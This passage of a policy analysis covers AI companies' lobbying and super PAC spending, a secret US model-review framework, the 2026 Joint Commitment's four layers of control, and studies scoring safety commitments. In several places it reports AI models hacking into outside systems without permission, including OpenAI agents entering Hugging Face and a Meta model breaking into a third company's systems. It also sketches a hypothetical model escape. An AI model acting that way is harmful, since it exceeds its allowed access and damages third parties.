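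Leading the Future (2026) reported to the Federal Election Commission that it had received $50.3 million by the end of 2025 and another $25.2 million in the first three months of 2026. This total of $75.5 million is much less than the $125 million that Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, attributes to the filings. The larger figure seems to come from the committee's own announcements. According to NOTUS, a Washington news site, it also covered affiliated super PACs and nonprofit groups, and such nonprofits don't have to name their donors.

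The bank balance supports the lower figure of $75.5 million. Koltai found that the lead committee had paid out about $52 million by the eve of the election, most of it to two affiliates, one for each party. That would leave $23.5 million, and Stan reported that the network finished with just over $20 million. If the committee had received $125 million, it should have had about $73 million left.

The Leading the Future network spent $37.6 million on 50 federal races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. That is less than half of the $79 million that all AI super PACs spent on races for Congress. A rival network, Public First, which is funded mainly by Anthropic, spent $23.3 million, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Public First supports stricter rules, so its spending should not be counted as money spent to keep rules weak. Critics suspect that the policies it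 favours would also help Anthropic's business.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him, and Public First spent $13.2 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's spending may therefore have helped to defeat one supporter of regulation without reducing the number in Congress. It could still deter other legislators from supporting regulation.

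Election results are a poor measure of what such spending achieves. A committee that backs nine certain winners and one loser can report a 90% success rate without having changed anything. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the vote that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest spending in such a race supported a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Koltai found that the advertisements often did not mention AI, so they are also weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation. Leading the Future paid for one that praised a Democrat for fighting Trump's movement and another that praised a Republican for belonging to it.

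The network copied its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. According to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, Fairshake spent $200 million on the 2024 elections, and a bill on digital currencies later became law. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman, one of the AI donors, told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to trace the decision to pressure from employees.

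Meta put $45 million into its own political committee that fights state AI bills and was putting $65 million into two more, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). These figures are reported commitments rather than spending, and they may overlap. Federal reports omit much of what companies spend on state candidates, who, if elected, would vote on the laws Meta opposes.

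Ordinary lobbying totals are too broad to add to these sums. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta spent $26.29 million lobbying the US government in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, but that figure covers every subject Meta lobbies on.

### The companies' case

The complaint about legal uncertainty had some basis in July 2025. When the Code appeared, just over three weeks before the rules took effect, the AI Office had not issued its guidelines on how they applied. Caroli and Uuk replied that companies had known the duties and the starting date since 2024, and that regulators could not impose fines for another year. Caroli had worked on the Act in the European Parliament, and Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, took part in the drafting. Their reply is a good answer to the demand for a two-year delay, but a weaker one to a company that wanted a few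 months to read the guidelines.

Startups also worried about compliance costs. One signatory of the June letter told Sifted that large companies could afford them, so the rules would lead to "less innovation and more concentration". This is the raising-rivals'-costs argument from a small firm's perspective. It applies more to the rules for high-risk systems than to the Safety and Security chapter, which concerns only a handful of developers.

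The chief executives also complained of overlapping rules, though their letter did not identify any two that overlapped. In the United States, the equivalent complaint is that each state may write its own AI law. The burden on companies depends on what those laws require. If three states set different deadlines for reporting an accident, a company can satisfy all of them by meeting the shortest. If one state requires it to publish something that another requires it to keep secret, it cannot comply with both. A single national law would solve either problem, even if it were as strict as the strictest state's. Leading the Future wants a national law that is also light, but the problem of differing state laws is only a reason for a single law, not a light one.

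Axios reported that donors to the American committees argue regulation could make the United States lose to China. The European chief executives made a similar appeal to global competition without naming China. The rules bind Chinese and French developers equally within the EU. But European and American companies could still fall behind elsewhere if safety work delayed their releases and Chinese companies selling outside the EU did none. The size of that effect depends on how much the rules add to what developers already do. Caroli and Uuk note that the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading developers, had acknowledged in early 2025 that the Code largely matched the industry's best practices. If so, following it should take those developers little extra time. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the final safety chapter went far beyond current practice, which would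 increase both the competitive disadvantage and the gain in safety.

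## What companies proposed and what they signed in 2026

In 2026 the US government reached two voluntary agreements with frontier developers. One is a procedure for reviewing models before release, and its text is secret. The other is the Joint Commitment, which fits on a page. Several of these companies also published plans for how governments should regulate AI, and some of those plans went much further than anything the companies signed.

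### The secret framework for reviewing models

President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. It instructed a group led by the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. A developer may decline, because the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

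Declining might have hurt the companies, however. While officials were working on the framework, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks before releasing it widely. De Mooy thinks developers probably calculated that resisting would do them more harm than complying. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a person familiar with the talks similarly said that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

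In July, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three companies submitted their edits jointly. *报道：特朗普政府即将敲定AI自愿监管框架*, an article by 杨 on a Chinese financial news site, attributes this account to the news site The Information, which cited three people with knowledge of the matter. The joint submission is clear evidence that the companies coordinated, but it does not show what they asked for or whether they got it.

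On 4 August officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that those present agreed to it, though one of her sources said only a handful of companies were in the room.

The same day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The order had classified the tests for advanced cyber capabilities and the threshold at which a model is covered, but not the framework itself. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that although the framework's details were unclassified, the government did not have to "broadcast them to everyone". The text was still unpublished in September, according to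 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they say the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition, according to Nolan's source. Companies should submit a model when it is almost ready to launch. During the review they must keep it in a high-security environment, log who uses it, and limit their own employees' access.

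### What the secrecy hides

Readers can trace influence on the EU Code by comparing drafts. To do the same for the American framework, they would need the July draft, the three companies' edits, the final text and any requests from other groups, none of which is public. The final text alone would show what the companies agreed to, but not what they had changed.

The 30-day limit was already in the June order, so it cannot have come from the July edits, although companies may have lobbied over the order too. The government probably proposed the limit on employees' access, because a company would be unlikely to ask to lose the use of its own best model for a month. But the companies might have bargained it down from a complete ban, and only the July draft could show whether they did.

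The exclusion of open models is harder to explain. A model can't be withdrawn once thousands of people have downloaded it, so reviewing it before release is, if anything, more useful than reviewing a closed one. One explanation is that the most worrying open models come from Chinese developers, who would not volunteer for an American review. Another is lobbying, since Google and others publicly endorsed open models in July.

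It isn't clear who gains from the exclusion. Nolan reports that some people think it helps companies trying to catch up, because they will face fewer obstacles. Others think customers will prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved. Because people disagree about who benefits, nobody can infer from the benefits which company asked for the exclusion.

Secrecy can also favor large companies, whether or not any of them wanted it, as Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Suppose two developers are about to finish equally capable models. One attended the briefing and has planned its launch around a 30-day review. The other learns at the last moment that its model qualifies, and must either postpone the launch by a month or skip the review and risk annoying the government. Companies that were not briefed may stay out because they know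 too little about the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Stan reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the text.

There are good reasons to keep some of the framework secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them, and a published list of dangerous capabilities might help an enemy. De Mooy accepts this but notes that American export controls have long combined secret methods with public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key. Companies can tell whether the rules apply to them without learning how the government tests their products. The White House could do the same for AI models. It did not answer Semafor's request for its reasons.

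Critics disagree about whether the framework is too weak or too strict, and neither side can check whether it is right. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" that could be more burdensome than the Biden administration's policy.

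### What five companies asked for

The companies' public proposals are much easier to study. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the main policy statements of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The companies differ most on whether anyone should be able to stop a release:

- **Anthropic** wants a new agency with the power to test frontier models and block any that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm.
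- **Microsoft** proposed in 2023 that a regulator should license advanced models, and also the data centers where companies train them.
- **Google** wants a new body, which industry would fund and the government would supervise. Developers would certify their own models to it before a "significantly more capable" release. Google presents this as an alternative to a discretionary power to block.
- **OpenAI** would make the government's existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the central testing body, but does not address whether it should be able to halt a release.
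- **Meta** rejects review before release. It suggests that companies give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training, and warns that a delay of "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead.

The plans differ in how they would handle a finished model that gives useful help to someone building a biological weapon. Under Anthropic's plan, the agency could forbid the release. Under Google's, the developer would have to certify the model despite the result to release it, which would at least put its name to a false or embarrassing statement. Under OpenAI's, the government would know about the danger but might have no power to act. Under Meta's, officials would have seen an earlier version of the model, which might not yet have been able to give that help.

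Microsoft updated its position in December, after the Joint Commitment. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for a law requiring government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also calls for legal limits on AI systems that improve themselves without meaningful human oversight, and for a law giving governments authority in advance to restrict access to computing power if a danger becomes serious enough.

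That is far from self-regulation, but Microsoft also wants governments to build on standards already emerging in the industry and to involve its experts "from the start". Although governments would keep the final authority, companies would have a say in designing the tests that determine what they may release. A stricter law could therefore leave them as much room for influence as a voluntary code.

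### Audits, transparency and state laws

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all want external audits, but they mean different things by them. OpenAI says every state AI law should require independent audits, a public safety framework and incident reporting. Google wants established audit firms to conduct annual audits, which would at first focus on whether a company had followed its own stated process. Such audits could have the same weakness as certification in the chemical industry, since a company can follow a process that does not work. Google also wants three procedural protections for audited companies. Microsoft's 2023 plan made outside testing part of licensing, and Meta's statement does not mention external audits.

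Anthropic's plan has the most detail on keeping assessors independent, including assigning them to companies at random. Suppose a developer chooses its own auditor and pays it $5 million a year, and a harsh report raises the chance that the developer will hire someone else next year from 10% to 60%. The harsh report then costs the auditor $2.5 million in expected fees. If an outside body assigns auditors at random, a harsh report doesn't change the auditor's chance of getting next year's work.

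Anthropic's transparency proposals are again the most extensive, and include a 15-day deadline for reporting the theft of a model's weights. Microsoft's 2023 plan included annual transparency reports. Meta says little about transparency, but is the only one of the five companies to call explicitly for cooperation with law enforcement on security incidents.

Anthropic and OpenAI both want the law to protect whistleblowers throughout the industry. Such a law would also bind their competitors, so supporting it puts a company at less of a disadvantage than making a promise that no other company keeps.

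The five also disagree about state laws. Anthropic opposes a federal law that overrides them unless it is at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposal. OpenAI recommends "reverse federalism", in which state laws become the basis for a national standard. States would continue to lead on child safety, energy and education, while the federal government would handle national security and highly technical reviews. Google has taken no explicit position on overriding state laws. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has criticized the current patchwork of rules. Meta's statement is mostly about cooperation with the federal government, and its political committees spend money to oppose state AI bills.

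OpenAI released the blueprint containing this idea on 2 June, the day after Trump's order and in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Two members of Congress were also circulating a draft federal AI bill. In Khan's account, federal policymakers were still looking for an approach when OpenAI offered them a complete framework. Releasing the blueprint at that point was a public form of agenda-setting. The blueprint is also somewhat at odds with the donations of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants national rules to override state AI laws.

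A company risks very little by asking Congress for strict laws like these if Congress is unlikely to pass them, and asking may improve its reputation. A company's willingness to act without a law is better evidence of what it wants. A developer that favors random assignment of auditors could let an outside body choose its auditor now, and one that favors incident reporting could publish its incidents.

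### The standards body and Cohere's objection

According to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been privately discussing an industry standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The same three companies saw the draft of the government's review framework.

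In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was helping to develop a plan for an industry-funded AI regulator, 杨 reports. It would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission and be modeled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Google's proposal looks much the same. Google may have influenced the Treasury, the Treasury may have influenced Google, or both may have copied an arrangement already familiar to financial lawyers.

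Cohere, a smaller developer that has signed the EU Code, objected that incumbents were writing the rules. Pielemeier and colleagues count it among the competitors that opposed the large companies' calls for regulation. If a standards body required every member to run a testing program that costs $10 million a year, the program would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 10% for one with $100 million.

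Whether this would be unfair depends on which models the standard covers. If it covers only models more capable than any the small company builds, the company pays nothing to comply. The threshold is therefore the main risk for Cohere, and a company outside the talks has no say in where the others set it. Cohere also has a commercial reason to complain, but its complaint may still be right. Small developers made a similar complaint about the government's secret framework.

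### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page text, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and published it with a page of signatures. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the accord is not limited to future, much smarter technology.

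The companies agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking or otherwise entering computer systems in unintended ways.
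2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

Suppose a model under test gets onto the internet and breaks into another company's server. The first layer should detect this and stop the model. The internal team then asks why the alarm took six hours to sound. The external auditor tests the repaired alarm and finds that it still misses one route. The board committee reads both reports and makes management close that route. The system becomes safer if everyone does their job, but none of the four layers involves telling the government, the public or even the owner of the server.

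The example resembles incidents that companies had already reported. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents, including the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These incidents probably influenced the accord's wording on hacking more than any policy paper did.

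Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Joint Commitment, although both had signed the White House commitments of 2023 and the EU Code. Two months later Microsoft called for compulsory testing, so its not signing is poor evidence that it wanted weaker rules. Meta signed, after refusing to sign the EU Code. The Joint Commitment requires much less of Meta than the EU Code does, since signatories don't have to satisfy a regulator and there is no copyright chapter.

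The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and they acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law. Unlike the Seoul commitments of 2024, the accord's four points include no promise to publish a safety framework or to stop developing a model whose risks the company cannot control. Its requirements for who must check the controls, both inside and outside the company, go further than Seoul's.

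### Which proposals survived

A voluntary agreement cannot create a regulator or change state laws, so the table separates measures that need a law from those the companies could have promised by themselves. The positions come from a comparison that Pielemeier and colleagues published a month after the signing. They indicate what each company favored around that time, rather than what it asked for at the White House.

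| Proposal | Backed by | Possible without a law? | In the Joint Commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government power to block a release | Anthropic, Microsoft | No | No |
| A continuing role for state laws | Anthropic, OpenAI | No | No |
| Government testing before release | Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | No, though the secret framework allows it |
| Certification to an industry-funded body | Google | Mostly | No |
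| Government access during training | Meta | Yes | No |
| External audit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Yes | Yes |
| Random assignment of auditors | Anthropic | Yes | No |
| Public reports on safety | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft | Yes | No |
| Reporting of incidents or stolen weights | Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | No |
| Common industry standards | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (in private talks) | Yes | Partly, through regular meetings |

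The signed code includes external audits but not the safeguard Anthropic proposed for the auditor's independence. Most of the omitted measures that needed no law would have given people outside the companies more information. These included publishing safety reports, disclosing incidents and protecting whistleblowers, and two of the six signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, favored all three. None of the five companies' main proposals included the fourth layer, the board committee, although some of the companies already had one.

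The companies signed less than some of them had asked for, possibly because the White House wanted all of them to sign. Suppose six companies would accept rules up to a strictness of 9, 8, 6, 5, 4 and 2 on a scale of ten. A text that all six will sign can go no higher than 2. If the host is willing to lose one signature, the text can go up to 4. Requiring every signature therefore gives the most reluctant company a great deal of influence, even if it never lobbies and the other five argue for stricter rules.

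Judging by the published positions, Meta is the most likely candidate for that role. But it accepted an external audit that its own statement had not mentioned, so it did not limit the text to its existing position. Trump, the host, may have been just as reluctant. He had resisted calls for new safety rules and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the text as "deliberately light-touch".

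Neither Basu nor Mascellino names the drafter, so the authorship is as unclear as that of the 2023 commitments. The difference between what some companies proposed and what all of them signed is evidence against the idea that a united industry pushed for the weakest possible text, but it does not show which company or official removed what.

### The December deadlines

The accord contained no dates, but on 3 December 2026 the White House announced deadlines after the six companies met with its AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum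 internal standards for those controls in place and "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The board committee has the softest deadline of the four layers, although it is the only one with authority over management. Companies are to "hire" an auditor by 1 January but only "aim to hold" a committee meeting by 1 February. A company with no auditor on 1 January has plainly missed its deadline, and a journalist could easily confirm that. If the committee has not met by 1 February, the company can reply that it aimed to hold a meeting but could not find a date.

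The firm deadline is also easier to meet than it sounds, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 31 December for a report due in 2028. Companies must also hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, so an auditor may start work without knowing what the company is supposed to achieve. A board committee that meets in January will probably have no audit to read, so it will have to rely on the company's own team, which may be only a few weeks old.

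These are early steps, and a company might reasonably hire its auditor first and ask it for advice on the standards. That would be efficient, but the auditor would then be checking controls it had helped design.

LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines "binding" but says the consequences of missing them are unknown. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary, which fits better because no penalty has been announced. The dates do make the accord easier to check, since before December a company could have said indefinitely that it was working on all four layers.

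### The case for the accord

Supporters argue that the accord is a practical step while Congress is unlikely to take a bigger one. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions open. Trump opposes federal legislation, as Duball reports, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has described a consensus in Congress as "elusive". If the realistic alternative was no agreement, even a weak accord may be an improvement.

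The signatories presented the agreement as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was not "the only thing we will ever do", and Amodei also called it "a start". Huang argued that safety and innovation do not conflict, because safety is how companies earn trust. Getting six fierce competitors, including Meta and xAI, to accept the same four layers is also an achievement. If one of them later dismisses its auditor or dissolves its board committee, the others and the press will have an agreed text to cite against it.

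Trump's adviser David Sacks took a different view. He announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, which Basu took to mean that he considered the job done. If the accord is a start, the companies would be expected to support laws that build on it, whereas if it is a substitute for a law, as the theory of heading off regulation would predict, they would be expected to cite it when they oppose such laws. The clause about eventually making the measures into law is compatible with both views.

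### The case against it

The most obvious objection to the accord is that nobody can enforce it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. When asked about misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could catch bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that usually acts against companies that break promises to consumers.

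Others object that the accord has no rules about who may audit. Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, argues that it does not define an auditor's qualifications, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that the audit left out the main risks. Customers could then mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement.

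Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships, work to defined criteria and submit to independent quality reviews. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, made a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026).

Both critics work for firms that would benefit from the rules they want. Schellman sells the accredited AI assurance that Desai discusses, as the article discloses. The summary of Sullivan's article is also open about his interest, saying that a credible market would protect careful auditors "from being undercut by those who don't" do the work properly. Accreditation rules could also keep out small technical groups that understand the models better than an accounting firm does. This is the same raising-rivals'-costs problem, among auditors instead of developers. Desai does acknowledge that the work needs both technical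 evaluators and assurance professionals, and warns against a process too expensive for small developers.

The auditors would earn the fees, which is a reason to check their argument, but it holds up fairly well. Anthropic, which would be paying them, also saw a need to protect their independence. There is separate evidence that competence matters. Nolan reports that in one of the incidents before the accord, a Meta model got onto the internet because an outside testing company, Irregular, had set up the test wrongly. The model then broke into a third company's systems. An incompetent assessor can therefore create a danger, and nothing in the accord would stop a developer from hiring one.

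The signatories could fix much of this without a law, since they have already promised to meet and agree on standards. They could publish minimum qualifications for auditors and let someone else choose each company's auditor. But the companies would still be writing the rules for their own auditors, and any company that expected a bad report would benefit from weak rules.

### Britain's Dumfries House Principles

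In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies signed ten principles for the responsible development of AI. The principles followed a meeting that King Charles III hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier. According to LaCasse, the text was written by the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States. The companies promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", to keep humans in control, and to protect the environment. The King mentioned "robust debate" and occasional disagreement during the talks, but did not say who had disagreed about what. It is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They are also broader than the Joint Commitment and harder to check, because an outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor much more easily than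 whether its model is honest by design. That may be one reason Microsoft, which stayed out of the American accord, signed them.

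## Studies that score whether companies keep their commitments

The first deadline under the Joint Commitment is 31 December 2026, so it is too early to judge whether its six signatories have kept it. Researchers have had longer to examine the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024. They usually break each promise into smaller criteria, search public documents for evidence that a company meets them, and add up the points.

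### Scoring a vague promise and a precise one

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and applied them to all 16 signatories. They used only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024, leaving out press reports and leaks. Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

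Amazon's results show that a vague commitment is easier to meet than a precise one. The companies had committed to "protecting children", with no further detail. Amazon got the point for this because it works with Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, to reduce the misuse of its AI for child exploitation. The companies had also promised a program for detecting insider threats, as strong as the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. Amazon got no point for that, because the researchers found no evidence of such a program for Nova, its main family of models. Of the 16 companies, 11 got the point for protecting children and two got the one for insider threats.

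Meta also got the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child exploitation there. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere.

The wording explains only part of the gap. Companies also have good reason to advertise their work for children and keep quiet about how they catch disloyal employees. Vague wording doesn't always help companies. "Empowering trust and safety teams" is just as vague, but only Google and Inflection got that point, because the researchers wanted evidence that the team had adequate resources or real authority.

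When a promise is vague, the scorer has to choose the standard, and companies can choose their own when they score themselves. Salesforce counted its bug bounty program towards its commitments, but the researchers found no evidence that the program covered its AI systems. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests addressing this problem by translating each promise into specific controls before the review starts.

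### Results for the White House commitments

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed last, scored 13%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% in the study's abstract but 23% in its results. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which has no points in the introduction but full marks in the detailed table. At least ten of the 16 companies scored zero, whichever average is correct.

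A zero means the researchers did not find enough evidence, so a company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the signatories had not promised to publish such evidence. The scores therefore measure disclosure as much as conduct. Outside inspections could distinguish the two, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), few outsiders have assessed whether developers follow even their own safety frameworks, partly because no standardized audit exists.

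Some of the promises in the study also did not apply to every company. The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-made audio and images, but half of the companies made no models that produce them, and most of those companies got the points anyway. The researchers acknowledge that securing model weights makes equally little sense for a company that hardly develops models, but companies usually scored zero on that commitment if there was no evidence that they had kept it.

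The effect of signing is even harder to determine. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Two extra months can't explain much of that gap, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already matched the commitments more closely. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they would probably have done so anyway to attract customers.

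Measuring the effect of signing would require scores from before 2023 and a comparison group that never signed. Suppose the signatories' scores had risen from 35% to 53%, while those of similar companies that did not sign rose from 25% to 41%. If both groups would otherwise have improved equally, signing would account for only two of the signatories' 18 percentage points. King and Lenox could make this comparison for the chemical industry because non-members also had to report their emissions. AI companies that sign nothing have had little obligation to report anything.

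### Results for the Seoul commitments

The simplest test of the Seoul commitments is whether each company published a safety framework. Twelve of the 20 eventual signatories did. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight that had not, including all three Chinese signatories. Mistral, also among the eight, has since signed the EU Code, which requires companies to have a framework but not to publish it in full.

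In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI examined what companies promise in the 12 published frameworks. They adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

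The study compares the frameworks with what older industries do and doesn't measure how many promises companies kept, so a company could keep every Seoul commitment and still score 18%. A company could also score well on promises it ignores. xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

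Stelling and colleagues graded companies' promises, so vague wording lowered a company's score. For example, saying "we may consider" a safeguard scored lower than saying "we will". Wang and colleagues graded what companies did, which meant a company could satisfy a vague promise by doing very little.

A framework that combined the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore promise much more just by copying their competitors. But none of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, so copying would not close this gap. The gap matters for the Joint Commitment's external audits because the companies have not promised to publish the findings.

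The rankings depend heavily on what the scorer counts. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, with 21% against 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also counts things like safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The study discloses this and publishes its reasons for all 780 scores so readers can check them.

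### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers much more than companies' promises. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, including current harms, governance and plans for controlling AI much more capable than today's. They used evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and companies' answers to a survey. Scores run from 0 for an F to 4 for an A. The previous edition was *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

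| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

OpenAI's lower grade reflects a change of 0.03, which is too small to mean much. The institute also added two indicators on current harms between the editions, so the scores are not strictly comparable. xAI's fall of 0.52 is more likely to be meaningful. The experts choose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check a grade as they can check Stelling and colleagues' scores.

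The experts' main complaint about the leading companies was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, even though the company loosened its promise to pause during that time. The grade also depends on detail and plans for outside review, and Anthropic's new framework has plenty of both.

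### How companies rewrote their own frameworks

A developer can revise its safety framework without outside approval, so it can keep every commitment in the current version by deleting those it would have broken. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through 12 revisions at seven companies. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% were weakened, removed or moved to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, and when these are counted, weakenings make up just under half of all changes.

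Zhu then checked whether a reader could have learned of each change from the company's own announcement or changelog. In the eight revisions that had either, 64% of the changes were not clearly announced. For about half of those, the company mentioned the general kind of change without saying what it was or whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment. Companies were less open about weakening a commitment (70% not clearly announced) than about strengthening one (52%).

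| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 (April 2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |

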